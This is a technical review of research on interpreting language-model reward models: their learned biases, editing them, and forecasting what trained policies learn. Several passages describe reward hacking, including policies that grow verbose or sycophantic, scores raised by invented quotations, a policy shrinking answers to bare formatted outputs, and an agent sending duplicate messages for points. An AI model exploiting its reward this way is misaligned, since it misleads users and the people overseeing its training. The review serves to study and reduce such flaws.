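where the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Over a whole episode the added terms cancel, except for the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot influence. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same.

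Suppose a grid game gives 1 point for reaching a goal, and someone adds a point for every step towards it and subtracts one for every step away. Ignoring discounting, every route from the start to the goal gets the same extra total. A plot of the new reward shows values on every square, but the reward is equivalent to 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Changes like this add the difference in some score, called a potential, between one state and the next. Jenner and Gleave train a small network to find the potential that makes the reward as sparse (mostly zeros) or as smooth from one step to the next as possible. The method only needs to query the reward, so it works on any network.

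When Jenner and Gleave deliberately complicated simple rewards, even with random potentials, their method recovered something close to the originals. In the gridworlds, rewards learned from comparisons or demonstrations stayed noisy and hard to read. In a driving task called mountain car, the learned rewards became simpler but kept some noise. Because the method cleaned up shaped versions of the true reward in that task, Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise is probably real error in what the network learned.

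Shaping can simplify rewards much less for language models. If the prompt is the starting state and the answer is the episode, shaping can only add a constant per prompt, which cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Jenner and Gleave also warn that two equivalent rewards can train different policies in practice, since shaping can make the best policy easier or harder to find. Razin and colleagues describe a similar case in language model training, where policies learn slowly from perfectly accurate reward models.

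### Features that raise or lower a score

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a text reward model with about seven billion parameters. The model was built on GPT-J, an older open language model, and trained on a public dataset of comparisons from Anthropic. They trained autoencoders on six of its layers, with 32,000 features per layer, and looked for the features that mattered on the 2,000 comparisons with the largest gap between the chosen and rejected answers.

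Ablating every feature in turn and rescoring the answers would have taken too long, so the researchers first estimated each feature's effect with a gradient-based method called attribution patching. They averaged the slope of the score over four points between the feature's actual value and zero, because the slope can vary over that range. They then ablated the 300 features with the largest estimates, one at a time, and measured the actual change in score. This takes about a hundredth as long as ablating all 32,000.

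The ablations catch features whose effect the estimate exaggerated, but not features it missed. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists known causes of such errors, including cancellation between effects of opposite sign. How often they occur seems to vary a lot between networks. Gradients did well in Guo and colleagues' tests on language models, but *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found a rank correlation of only 0.10 between estimated and measured effects in one model that controls robots.

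The reward model penalised web addresses. Several features responded to pieces of an address, such as the "://" after "https" or the slash after ".com", and lowered the score. An answer consisting of invented addresses scored lower than an irrelevant fact about Paris. Another feature responded to "I don't know", and ablating it raised the score of one chosen answer from 4.79 to 6.02. Ablating a feature that penalised repetition had a large effect on exact repeats, a small effect on paraphrases and no effect on answers without repetition.

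Riggs and Brinkmann then used the features to write answers that scored higher than they deserved. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the statement that Paris is France's capital raised its score. Telling users that they were right and the assistant was wrong also raised the score, including on questions about novels, planets and whales. Someone who knew only the feature labels could therefore predict whether these edits would raise or lower the score.

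The labels accounted less well for the size of the effects. Ablating the five strongest address features did not raise the scores of the answers with addresses to that of the fact about Paris. Ablating the four thank-you features lowered the score to that of the plain answer in only a couple of the versions tested. Ablating features that seemed to respond to film titles and famous names changed the score, but Riggs could not write an answer that exploited these features and suspected that they responded to items in a list instead.

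Other researchers raised several objections in the comments, and one of them had counted strings in the training data. "https://" occurred only in the rejected answer in 940 comparisons and only in the chosen answer in 199. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165. Anyone with the dataset could have guessed the direction of both penalties without examining the reward model's internals. It is unclear whether the reward model scores the 199 exceptions incorrectly or has other features that correct for the penalty.

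Riggs agreed with a second objection, that the reward model was weak. On its own training data, it scored chosen answers an average of 1.36 points higher than rejected ones. That is barely more than the 1.2 points by which ablating the "I don't know" feature changed the score of a single answer. A stronger reward model might have fewer such crude features.

The edited answers were also unlike anything an assistant would write. A reward model can score ordinary answers sensibly and still give odd scores to a fact with a thank-you attached, and Riggs thought this was the most likely explanation for that example. Training also has little to reinforce if the starting policy almost never thanks itself. The penalty on web addresses is more likely to affect what a policy learns, because assistants do write them.

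### Attribution and patching in two reward models

Nadaf tested how well a cheap reading of a reward model's parts agrees with interventions. The test used two public reward models with eight billion parameters each, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 and ArmoRM. Both have 32 layers, and each layer contains an attention component, which brings in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a small network that processes each token separately. Every component adds its output to a running total, so the score is exactly

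r = w · (starting activations) + sum over 64 components of w · (component's output) + b

apart from a rescaling step at the end. The attribution of a component is its term in this sum, or the difference in that term between a preferred and a dispreferred answer. For patching, the library runs the model on the preferred answer but replaces one component's output with its output on the dispreferred answer.

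Attribution and patching can disagree in the web-address example. Suppose an early component detects an address, and a late component reads this signal and subtracts 1.2 points from the score. The early component writes nothing in the direction of w, so its attribution is 0, while the late component's is −1.2. Removing the early component's signal raises the score by 1.2, because the late component then has no signal to read. If a third component further on compensates for the loss of the late one, removing the late one doesn't change the score. Attribution then ranks the late component first, while patching ranks the early one first.

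Nadaf ranked the 64 components by the size of their attribution and of their patching effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings:

| Comparison tested | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean | −0.256 | −0.027 |

If attribution predicted causal importance, these numbers would be close to 1. However, each correlation in the table comes from a single comparison between two answers, while the study's other measurements used about 695 comparisons per model. Patching all 64 components takes about 30 minutes per comparison, while attribution takes about ten seconds. Individual components also strongly influenced the correlations. On the ArmoRM correctness pair, the ordinary correlation was +0.42, while the rank correlation was +0.125.

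The Skywork helpfulness pair also raises doubts about the patching. The last MLP had by far the largest attribution, at 5.60 points, yet patching the late MLPs had almost no effect. Nadaf explains this by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for the missing component. Redundancy cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because no later component exists to compensate, and replacing its output at the last token should change the score by roughly its attribution.

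The way the library handles answers of different lengths is a more likely cause. It copies activations position by position, up to the length of the shorter answer. If the preferred answer is longer, its last token keeps its own activations. The reward model computes the score from that token, so a swap in the last layer cannot affect the score.

Patching the early layers seems to have too large an effect. Patching the first MLP changed the score by 30.31 points, almost five times the average gap of 6.4 between the two answers in a helpfulness comparison. Replacing the whole answer would usually change the score far less, so the patch probably disrupted the network's processing instead of transferring a preference. The library includes a check for activations far outside their normal range, but the reported comparison used the ordinary patcher.

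ArmoRM combines 19 scores with weights that depend on the prompt, so it has no fixed direction w, and the library uses the average of the 19 directions instead. It is still unknown how far attribution and causal importance usually diverge in reward models, because six comparisons and a questionable patching procedure are not enough to establish it.

The measurements on larger samples are more reliable but less useful for forecasting, because they show where the network computes its score without identifying any trait a policy might learn. The last MLP was among the ten components with the largest attribution in at least 192 of 200 comparisons in each category. In Skywork, the preference for one answer reached half its final size about 90% of the way through the layers.

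The library also tests for named biases by scoring pairs of answers that differ in one trait. Skywork penalised confident wording and formatting, while ArmoRM rewarded them. Both models strongly penalised sycophancy. But the tests used only three pairs for length, two each for confidence, formatting and sycophancy, and one for repetition. The reported statistic, Cohen's d, is the average difference in score divided by the standard deviation of the differences. With two pairs, it mostly measures how similar the two differences are. Differences of −1.0 and −1.2 have a standard deviation of 0.1 and give a d of −11, while the much larger differences −10 and −1 give −1.2. A single pair has no spread, so the result for repetition was infinite. Nadaf treats these figures as rough indications and recommends at least 30 pairs per trait.

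Nadaf also estimated a direction for each concept by averaging the difference in activations between examples with and without the concept, then measured how closely the direction aligned with w and how the score changed as more of the direction was added. In Skywork, the score rose in a straight line for all six concepts, most steeply for agreement. This adds little causal evidence, because by default the library adds the direction after the last layer, where the score is little more than a weighted sum. A straight line is then almost guaranteed, and the slope gives the same information as the alignment. The ratio between the two is nearly the same for every concept, between 2.8 and 3.0. The concept labels are also doubtful. Confidence and hedging should point in roughly opposite directions, but both are positively aligned with w, at 0.261 and 0.245. Part of each direction may come from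 something else that the positive examples had in common.

### Finding biases from outside

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, searched for biases using only the scores. They count a trait as a bias if adding it to an answer raises the average score while Claude Sonnet 4.5, a strong language model standing in for human readers, usually prefers the version without it. Other language models write the two versions, with instructions to change as little else as possible.

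The search begins with 20 handwritten topics, such as Python debugging or requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, and generated prompts for each. Six open language models answer the prompts. Another language model then reads several answers to the same prompt, along with their scores, and proposes traits that set the high-scoring ones apart. Its instructions don't mention that the goal is to find flaws in a reward model, since that might lead it to suggest only well-known ones. In each later round, the program measures each trait's effect on the score and on Claude's preference, keeps the most promising traits, and requests four variations of each. The remaining traits are tested on new prompts with three different rewriters, subjected to a strict correction for the number of traits tested, and checked by hand.

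The researchers applied this to Skywork-V2-8B, which at the time ranked first on a leading benchmark for reward models and came from the same developer as the older model Nadaf studied. They found 17 candidates in seven of the 20 topics, and ten held up in statistical tests on a final set of prompts that the search had not used.

The most surprising preference, on questions about politics, was for triple spaces between words, which appeared in none of the sampled answers. The search started from a typing error in one answer and proposed spelling mistakes, which lowered the score by 0.40. Doubled words lowered it by 0.76, extra spacing raised it by 0.91, and triple spaces raised it by 0.41.

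A more worrying bias appeared on questions about invented events, where the search found that a made-up quotation from an official raised the score. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy suspected a broader preference, so they tested false but plausible details in general and measured an increase of 2.52 points. Claude preferred those answers only 16% of the time. An automatically generated description of a bias can therefore be correct but too narrow.

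Results also varied with the prompts. On a broad mixture of 512 prompts, the reward model favoured only one of seven formatting traits, bold type. On 64 requests for how-to guides, it also strongly favoured lists. An audit without how-to questions would have missed the preference for lists.

To find out what the search misses, the researchers added artificial biases to a reward model's scores. They adjusted the score whenever an answer began with a word like "Sure" or contained headers or a list, and they added random noise. The language model still proposed the right trait when the noise was much larger than the bias, but did so less reliably when nearly all or nearly none of the sampled answers had the trait. These tests covered only the first step, and the success rates are imprecise because each setting had ten runs. The results suggest the search would find an obvious, widespread bias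 but could easily miss a rare one.

*RewardExplainer* extends this approach by training a language model to explain individual scores. An explanation passes if the lower-scoring answer's score rises when the named behaviour is added to it, and the higher-scoring answer's score falls when the behaviour is removed. Even after the explainers were trained on the results of such tests, their explanations passed only 38–48% of the time. The same explanations could be used to predict correctly which answer the reward model preferred in 82–92% of cases. A description can therefore predict a reward model's choices well without naming what causes them.

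None of these studies trained a language model against the reward model it examined, but Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy report how often the sampled answers already had each trait, which is useful for forecasting what a policy would learn. Eight of the 17 traits occurred in 2% of answers or fewer. Another six occurred in more than 10%, including praise for a conspiracy believer's "vigilance", at 33%. If a policy started out behaving like the six models that wrote the samples, a trait found in 33% of answers would change about 11 times as much early in training as one found in 2%, assuming that adding either trait raised the score equally. The use of triple spaces would not change unless the policy happened to write some. The researchers warn that a policy may never learn some of the biases they found.

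### What the internals add

None of these studies ran an internal and an external search on the same reward model with the same budget. The closest comparison comes from Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, who say they first tried to find undesirable autoencoder features that raise the reward. They describe this as "not as fruitful" but still worth pursuing. *SAFER* (2025) points out that autoencoder research has mostly concerned text generation, and the tools may improve.

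In principle, internals should help most with traits that are missing from the sampled answers. A researcher can compute the alignment between a feature's direction and w from the weights alone, and so can list the last-layer features that would raise the score without first finding an answer that contains them. Nadaf proposed ranking features by this alignment as a next experiment but had not run it. Labelling the features still requires texts on which they are active. Hidden triggers would be a good test, because a search based on ordinary samples would rarely find them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* uses autoencoders to study contradictory preferences, including some caused by planted triggers.

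Examining a reward model's internals can also help separate the causes of a score. When a commenter asked what autoencoders offered beyond reading high-scoring answers and editing them, Riggs replied that edits often change more than the editor intends. Shortening an answer may also remove its final full stop, and punctuation had its own effect on the score. A list of active features shows which other influences on the score changed with the edit. RATE's double rewriting cancels such side effects on average but does not identify them.

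The clearest practical gain so far is in repairing biases that researchers already know about. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five strong reward models, including preferences for length, sycophancy, overconfidence and the style of particular language models. They reduced some of these with a linear edit to the activations, using few labelled examples and without making the scores worse overall. This does not show what a policy trained on the edited scores would do. The edit did not work on other biases. These probably do not lie along a single direction, and if so, any one labelled feature will understate them, as the web-address features did in GPT-J.

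## Linking features of the reward model to features of the policy

To fully test whether a reward model's internals predict what a policy learns, researchers would need to identify the reward model's internal features, predict from them which traits a policy will acquire, train the policy, and score the prediction. No published study appears to have done all of this. Wang and colleagues come closest because they fixed their predictions before 54 training runs, but they based them on scores and sampled answers, not the reward model's internals. Other researchers have made predictions from the concepts in preference data, without using the reward model. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* leaves tracking a reward model's features during a policy's training to future work.

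Existing studies cover parts of the link between reward model features and policy features. Some look for signs of the reward inside a trained policy. Others edit a reward model and train policies against the edited version, or trace a reward model's preferences back to the language model it was built on.

### Looking for the reward inside a trained policy

In *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) asked whether a trained policy's activations reveal what it was rewarded for. "Learned feedback patterns" is their term for changes in activations that are caused by training and help the policy score well. They replaced the reward model with a word list, the VADER lexicon, so that they could check their results against a known reward. VADER gives each word a sentiment rating from −4 to +4, averaged over ten people. The reward for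 a film review was the sum of its words' ratings divided by five, limited to the range from −10 to +10. They used PPO with this reward to train three small language models, of 70 to 160 million parameters, to continue reviews.

The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the five layers whose weights had changed most. They compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" served as an estimate of the reward the policy associates with "great". The distance between "awful" and "okay", with a minus sign, did the same for "awful". A linear probe learned to predict these values from the autoencoders' output, and the researchers compared its predictions with the lexicon:

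| Model | Rank correlation with the lexicon | Positive words given the right sign | Negative words given the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.042 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.093 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 0.023 | 76% | 84% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the probe ranked the words exactly as the lexicon does. Only the correlation for Pythia-160M differs from zero by more than chance would explain. In GPT-Neo, the probe gave "precious" a value of −0.81, although its rating in the lexicon is +2.7.

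The signs look much better, but they are weak evidence that the policy learned anything from the reward. The researchers attached the minus sign to negative words when they prepared the probe's training data, so the probe only had to tell positive words from negative ones. A language model can probably do that before any reinforcement learning. The researchers did not run the probe on the starting policies, and their baseline was a linear model with random weights. The signs are also hard to reconcile with the correlations. If half the words were positive and half negative, signs this accurate would produce a rank correlation of about 0.3 on their own, so the two measurements probably cover different or very unbalanced sets of words.

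A second experiment has the same weakness. Marks and colleagues used DPO to train these models and a two-billion-parameter Gemma model, once on data that favours helpful, harmless answers and once on data that favours toxic ones. Probes then distinguished rewarded texts from penalised ones with at least 99.8% accuracy. The accuracy was equally high for both goals, as one would expect if the probes were simply detecting toxicity, which a model can represent without having learned to produce or avoid it.

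Interventions gave more modest results. GPT-4 described the autoencoder features and marked those related to the training task. Setting these features to zero lowered the average reward from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160M and from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70M, but left it unchanged at 1.43 in GPT-Neo. Removing an equal number of unrelated features might also have lowered the reward, but the paper gives no figures for this.

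The only comparison with a starting policy is in an appendix and uses a sentiment classifier as the reward. GPT-4 mentioned opinions or reviews of films in 21 of its 50 descriptions of features in the trained Pythia-70M, against 13 of 50 before training. All the texts were film reviews, which Marks and colleagues suspect skewed the descriptions. They conclude that they cannot tell from this comparison whether the model had properly internalised the reward.

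The probe's errors were smaller for words that the trained policy wrote more often, which bears on forecasting what a policy learns. A policy gets feedback only on what it writes, so it may have learned the values of common words and little about rare ones. But language models also represent common words better for other reasons. These models are tiny by current standards, and a larger policy might retain much more of the reward.

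### One set of features for a whole training run

Comparing a policy before and after training requires features that mean the same thing at both times. Separately trained autoencoders number their features arbitrarily, so feature 500 in one has no relation to feature 500 in another. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoid this problem by training a single autoencoder on activations from the starting policy and all the saved checkpoints. They then freeze it and measure each feature's drift, which is its average activation at the end of training minus its average at the start.

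The main policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics with GRPO for 600 steps. The reward came from a rule instead of a reward model. An answer earned 1 point if it was correct and inside the required tags or box, and 0 otherwise. Most of the change occurred near the output and in about ten of the 12,288 features. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Features for the objects and units in the problems grew weaker.

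Du and colleagues also looked for features that rose with the reward and again found mostly formatting. A feature for paragraph breaks had a correlation of 0.93 with the reward. But there were only 13 checkpoints, and any feature that rises steadily during training will correlate with a reward that also rises steadily.

A steering experiment provides better evidence. The researchers added the directions of the strengthened features to the starting policy's activations, without training it, and graded the answers in three ways. Strict accuracy is the share of answers that are correct and in the wrapper, lenient accuracy is the share that are correct with or without the wrapper, and the wrapper rate is the share that are in the wrapper, whether or not they are correct.

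| Policy | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Wrapper rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Starting policy with the features added | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The 95% confidence intervals for 0.192 and 0.175 overlap almost completely, so steering did about as well as training. But the result depends on the steering strength. The table shows the best of four strengths, and the strongest reduced strict accuracy to zero. Random directions produced no comparable improvement.

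The added features therefore reproduce the main effect of the short training run, which was to make the policy put its answers in the wrapper. A forecaster could have predicted this effect by reading the rule, which requires a wrapper, and sampling the starting policy, which used one in only 9% of its answers. The autoencoder could not have helped with that forecast, because its training data included activations from the finished run.

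Du and colleagues also repeated the training with REINFORCE and RLOO, two simpler alternatives to PPO, and with a stronger version of GRPO. The average correlation between the resulting feature drifts was 0.42. Among the most affected features, GRPO and REINFORCE overlapped more in those they suppressed (0.61) than in those they strengthened (0.28). The rule rewarded the same thing each time, so predicting feature changes would also require accounting for the algorithm and the strength of training.

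The length of training matters too. About 86% of the strengthening happened in the first 50 steps. Another 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate raised lenient accuracy from 0.300 to 0.408, a gain that formatting alone cannot explain. Some features seem to be necessary for arithmetic, because removing them from the trained policy lowered lenient accuracy on school mathematics problems from 0.358 to 0.242. But activating them in the starting policy recovered only 0.06 of a 0.34 gain from training. These features stay active as a trained policy writes but fade in the starting policy.

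In another run, which was heavily trained, the average answer to a training prompt shrank from 205 tokens to 9. A forecaster could easily predict this shortcut from the rule, since a bare answer in the wrapper earns full reward. But the same policy kept writing solutions of normal length on other mathematics problems, which a forecaster could not have predicted from the rule.

Learned behaviour can also spread to actions that earn no reward. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that earned 0.02 points per message during some phases of a game and learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A forecast based on the reward would have predicted the duplicate messages but not the diary entries. The researchers found the diary entries by hand while investigating an autoencoder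 feature for duplicate messages, and they note that most of the causal relationships in their study remain untested.

*IR³* (2026) works backwards from a policy's behaviour, using inverse reinforcement learning to reconstruct a reward function. It then splits that function's score into autoencoder features. This can help explain why a policy behaves badly, but only after the behaviour has been observed.

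### Editing a reward model and training on the result

Editing the reward model allows a more controlled test, because two policies can start from the same weights and train on the same prompts with only the reward differing. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *BiasReducer*, changing only w, the weights of the reward model's final scoring layer.

Their method starts with an encoder similar to a sparse autoencoder, which they train on the differences in final activations between chosen and rejected answers. It reserves one feature for each of seven traits: length, verbosity, formatting, emoji and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. Measurements such as word counts, together with rewrites that increase or decrease most of the traits, teach the encoder which feature stands for which trait. For each feature, the researchers then compute C, the covariance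 between the final activations and the feature's activation. C is the direction in which the activations tend to move when the trait increases. The edit removes some of the scoring layer's weight along C:

w′ = w − λ × (w · C / C · C) × C

When λ = 1, the edited score has zero covariance with the feature on the data used to compute C. For each trait, the researchers choose the λ that changes the scores most while lowering accuracy on held-out comparisons by no more than two percentage points.

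Early changes in a trait follow its covariance with the reward, so if this edit brings that covariance to zero, the trait should not change at first. This prediction holds only if the covariance is also zero among the policy's own answers to the same prompt, and if the feature tracks the trait closely. The average correlation between a feature and its trait was 0.55 on held-out comparisons, so the edit should weaken the pressure on a trait without removing it.

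Liu and colleagues tested the edited reward models on comparisons in which the worse answer has more superficial appeal. Editing along C raised accuracy on three such benchmarks by an average of 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0 percentage points, while editing along the feature's own decoder direction raised it by only about half a point on each. The difference may arise because the reward model responds mostly to whatever tends to occur with the trait, which C also captures. An ordinary autoencoder, with each trait matched afterwards to the feature that correlated best, also gave smaller gains. The features that worked best were ones the researchers had named in advance, so the method tests traits they already suspect and does not discover new ones.

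For the training runs, the researchers chose a reward model based on Mistral-7B with an unusually strong taste for style. On comparisons where people had preferred the shorter answer, and the longer one had at least as much formatting, the original version agreed with people only 20% of the time. The edited version agreed 56% of the time. Two policies, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each trained once with the original scores and once with the edited ones, for 80 rounds of GRPO. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged their answers to 100 new prompts:

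| Policy | Reward model | Needlessly verbose | Sycophantic | Average words | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | before training | 53% | 6% | 274 | 4.24 |
| Qwen3-4B | original | 74% | 8% | 331 | 4.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | edited | 58% | 4% | 285 | 4.53 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | before training | 66% | 6% | 301 | 3.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | original | 70% | 11% | 318 | 4.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | edited | 55% | 3% | 291 | 4.01 |

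Verbosity changed as expected from the edit in both policies. Training against the original reward model made Qwen much wordier, and the edit prevented most of this increase. Llama ended less verbose than it started when trained on the edited scores. Sycophancy was also lower than with the original reward model, but the counts are small. Qwen gave eight sycophantic answers with the original reward model and four with the edited one, a difference that could easily be chance, and each condition had only one training run. The paper does not report overconfidence figures for the trained policies, although Claude was instructed to judge whether each answer expressed more certainty than its reasoning supported.

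The edited scoring layer combined up to four corrections, and the experiment does not separate their effects. The sycophancy correction alone slightly lowered this reward model's accuracy on all three benchmarks. The policies may have become less sycophantic because of a different correction, or because shorter answers have less space for flattery. The judge also looked for only three faults, so it could miss other traits that a policy may learn to exploit when length no longer raises its reward.

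The study did not test a random edit of similar size, so other disruptions of the scores might also have reduced verbosity. It is less plausible that the edit reduced verbosity merely by weakening the reward, because GRPO cancels out a uniform weakening and Qwen's quality improved more with the edited scores than with the original ones.

The same edit shortened the average answer by 46 words in one policy and 27 in the other, so the reward model alone did not determine the size of the effect. Best-of-n selection predicted it fairly closely. When Liu and colleagues used the original and edited scores to select from the same 16, 64 or 256 answers, the edit lowered the share of verbose answers by 6–10 percentage points for Qwen and 12–15 points for Llama. After GRPO, the differences were 16 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama. This check does not require training a policy or, once the edit exists,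 examining the reward model's internals any further.

Fein and colleagues used best-of-n selection as their only test of transfer. Their edit looks different but is mathematically of the same kind. They average the final activations of answers with a trait and of answers without it, and take the difference as a direction p, scaled to length 1. They then remove the part of each answer's activations that lies along p before computing the score. Because the score is a weighted sum, this is the same as changing the weights:

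w · (h − (p · h) p) = (w − (w · p) p) · h

The two methods differ in how they find the direction and how far they move along it. Fein and colleagues tested their length edit on five reward models, using 64 answers to each of 512 general prompts. The edit reduced the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. On mathematics problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the share of selected answers that were correct rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. They say they did not examine how much policies learn these biases, and that the starting policy, the algorithm and the sampling may all matter.

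Their measurements also show why the usual prediction, that a policy will learn to give longer answers, can fail. An older reward model gave padded solutions to mathematics problems higher scores, while several newer ones penalised padding so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the length bias should therefore shorten a policy's answers with the older model and lengthen them with the newer ones. The bias also depends on the prompts, since one of the newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores on a broad benchmark.

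All five reward models also preferred a wrong answer stated plainly to the same answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". The edit reduced this preference, which implies that a policy trained on the edited scores would express more doubt. Neither study tests this, because Liu and colleagues also do not report whether their trained policies are overconfident.

The two papers seem to disagree about sycophancy. Fein and colleagues could not reduce a reward model's agreement with users' wrong suggestions without also reducing its agreement with correct ones, while Liu and colleagues report less sycophantic policies after a linear edit. Both results can be true, because Claude counted only unwarranted flattery and agreement and would have missed it if a policy had also stopped agreeing with users who were right. The studies also used different reward models.

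*Features as Rewards* (2026) shortens the reading link by building the reward from internal features. A probe uses a language model's activations to estimate the model's confidence in an answer's claims, and the policy trains on that estimate to hallucinate less. During training, the probe reads the activations of the frozen starting model, so the policy cannot raise its reward simply by changing its own activations. After training, the probe selected answers equally well using the trained policy's activations or the starting model's, which suggests that the features had kept their meaning. However, the policy had barely changed in other respects, and a longer run might alter the features more.

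### Preferences inherited from a base model

Developers sometimes build a reward model and a policy from the same pretrained language model, called the base model, so the two can resemble each other before any reinforcement learning. If a feature appears in both the reward model and the trained policy, the policy may have learned it from the reward, or both may have inherited it from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much of a base model's preferences a reward model retains.

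The researchers use exhaustive token search, a method Christian and others introduced in 2025. They give a reward model a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. They don't have to guess which words will matter, and the search is certain to find the highest-scoring one-token answer. In the 2025 work, a reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. The same developer used the same preference data to build another on Meta's Llama, which scored variants of "Freedom" highest.

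The 2026 study applied the search to ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. It grouped words using a published psychological word list that distinguishes agency (individual goals and success) from communion (relationships with others). Reward models based on Llama ranked agency words higher than those based on Gemma did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. The differences were medium-sized.

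The same split already existed in the language models. Llama gave relatively high probabilities to agency words and Gemma to communion words, both before and after instruction tuning. Christian and colleagues also treated the difference between two language models as an implicit reward, log(q/p), where p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. This is the reward, up to scale, that would turn Gemma into Llama under a KL penalty. In its raw form it gives too much weight to tokens that neither model would write, so they multiply it by the word's average probability:

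score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p)

A token whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a hundred million has a log ratio of 9.2 but a weighted score of almost zero, while one that rises from 10% to 40% has a log ratio of 1.4 and a weighted score of 0.35. To check the measure, the researchers trained a version of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted score recovered those words better than the alternatives did. In a comparison of the smaller Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 tokens and "Love" scored second lowest. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of models from the two families.

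To test whether preference data erases these differences, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training, then stabilised about a third of the way through without closing. Larger datasets reduced it further, and removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000. A large gap also remained between two public reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text.

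One can guess part of a reward model's preferences from its base model's word probabilities, without examining the reward model's internals. Christian and colleagues did not train any policies, but they expect the top-scoring words to be most visible in a trained policy. Under a KL penalty, however, the words' visibility also depends on how often the starting policy writes them.

The formula for the ideal policy shows how sharing a base with the reward model could affect a policy. Suppose that a Llama policy answers "Freedom" 80% of the time and "Love" 20%, that a Gemma policy does the reverse, and that a Llama-based reward model scores "Freedom" half a point higher than "Love". With β = 0.5, the odds of "Freedom" grow by a factor of 2.7 in both policies, which brings the Llama policy to 92% and the Gemma policy to 40%. The Llama policy ends up more extreme, but the Gemma policy changes more,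 by 20 percentage points against 12. Someone who looked only at the final policies would attribute to the reward a preference that the Llama policy mostly had from the start.

When a trait is rare and the training run is short, building the policy and the reward model from the same base model might also increase how much training changes the trait. If the base model makes the trait more common and the reward model inherits a tendency to score it highly, the policy produces more examples for training to reinforce.

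Fein and colleagues found a related effect in the style of longer answers. They measured how much more probable a given language model makes an answer than a panel of other models does, and correlated this with the answer's reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in magnitude but reached 0.2–0.4 for some language models. A policy whose natural style suits its reward model may therefore score higher without giving better answers. They suggest that this could partly explain an earlier finding that RLHF works better when the policy and the reward model share a base model.

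Liu and colleagues' training runs do not test any of this, because they used a reward model from the Mistral family to train Qwen and Llama policies. A direct test would train a Llama policy and a Gemma policy against each of two matched reward models, one Llama and one Gemma. Christian and colleagues have published suitable pairs of reward models, so only the policies would need to be trained.

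## Predicting preference training from the concepts in its data

Reward models and DPO policies learn from the same kind of comparisons, so a forecast of what either will learn can start from those comparisons before training. Counting strings in the data works for traits someone already suspects, such as the web addresses in Riggs and Brinkmann's reward model. Two papers from 2026 use sparse autoencoders to find the traits too, so no one has to suspect them first.

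### Preferences recorded in comparison data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, begin with a text-embedding model, which turns each answer into one list of numbers. For each pair of answers, they subtract one list from the other, and they train an autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder has only 32 features per dataset, about four of which are active for each pair. A language model describes each feature after reading five pairs that strongly activate it, and they keep the description only if it also fits the feature's activations on 300 other pairs. They then use a regression to estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, with length held constant.

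The first half of this procedure does not use the labels, because some preferences cannot show up in a dataset. If both answers in every pair use bullet points, the labels hold no information about whether people like bullet points, and training on the labels does not directly make bullet points more or less likely.

Across seven datasets, the features predicted the labels with an average AUC of 0.672, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A reward model with three billion parameters reached 0.766, so the features achieved about two-thirds of its improvement over chance. The share would probably be lower on a typical training mix, because Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and code, and embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is right.

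LMArena is a website where the public votes between two models' answers. The largest preference in its data was against refusals, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the refused requests were often toxic. In HH-RLHF, an older dataset from Anthropic, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points, so developers who mix such datasets train on contradictory signals.

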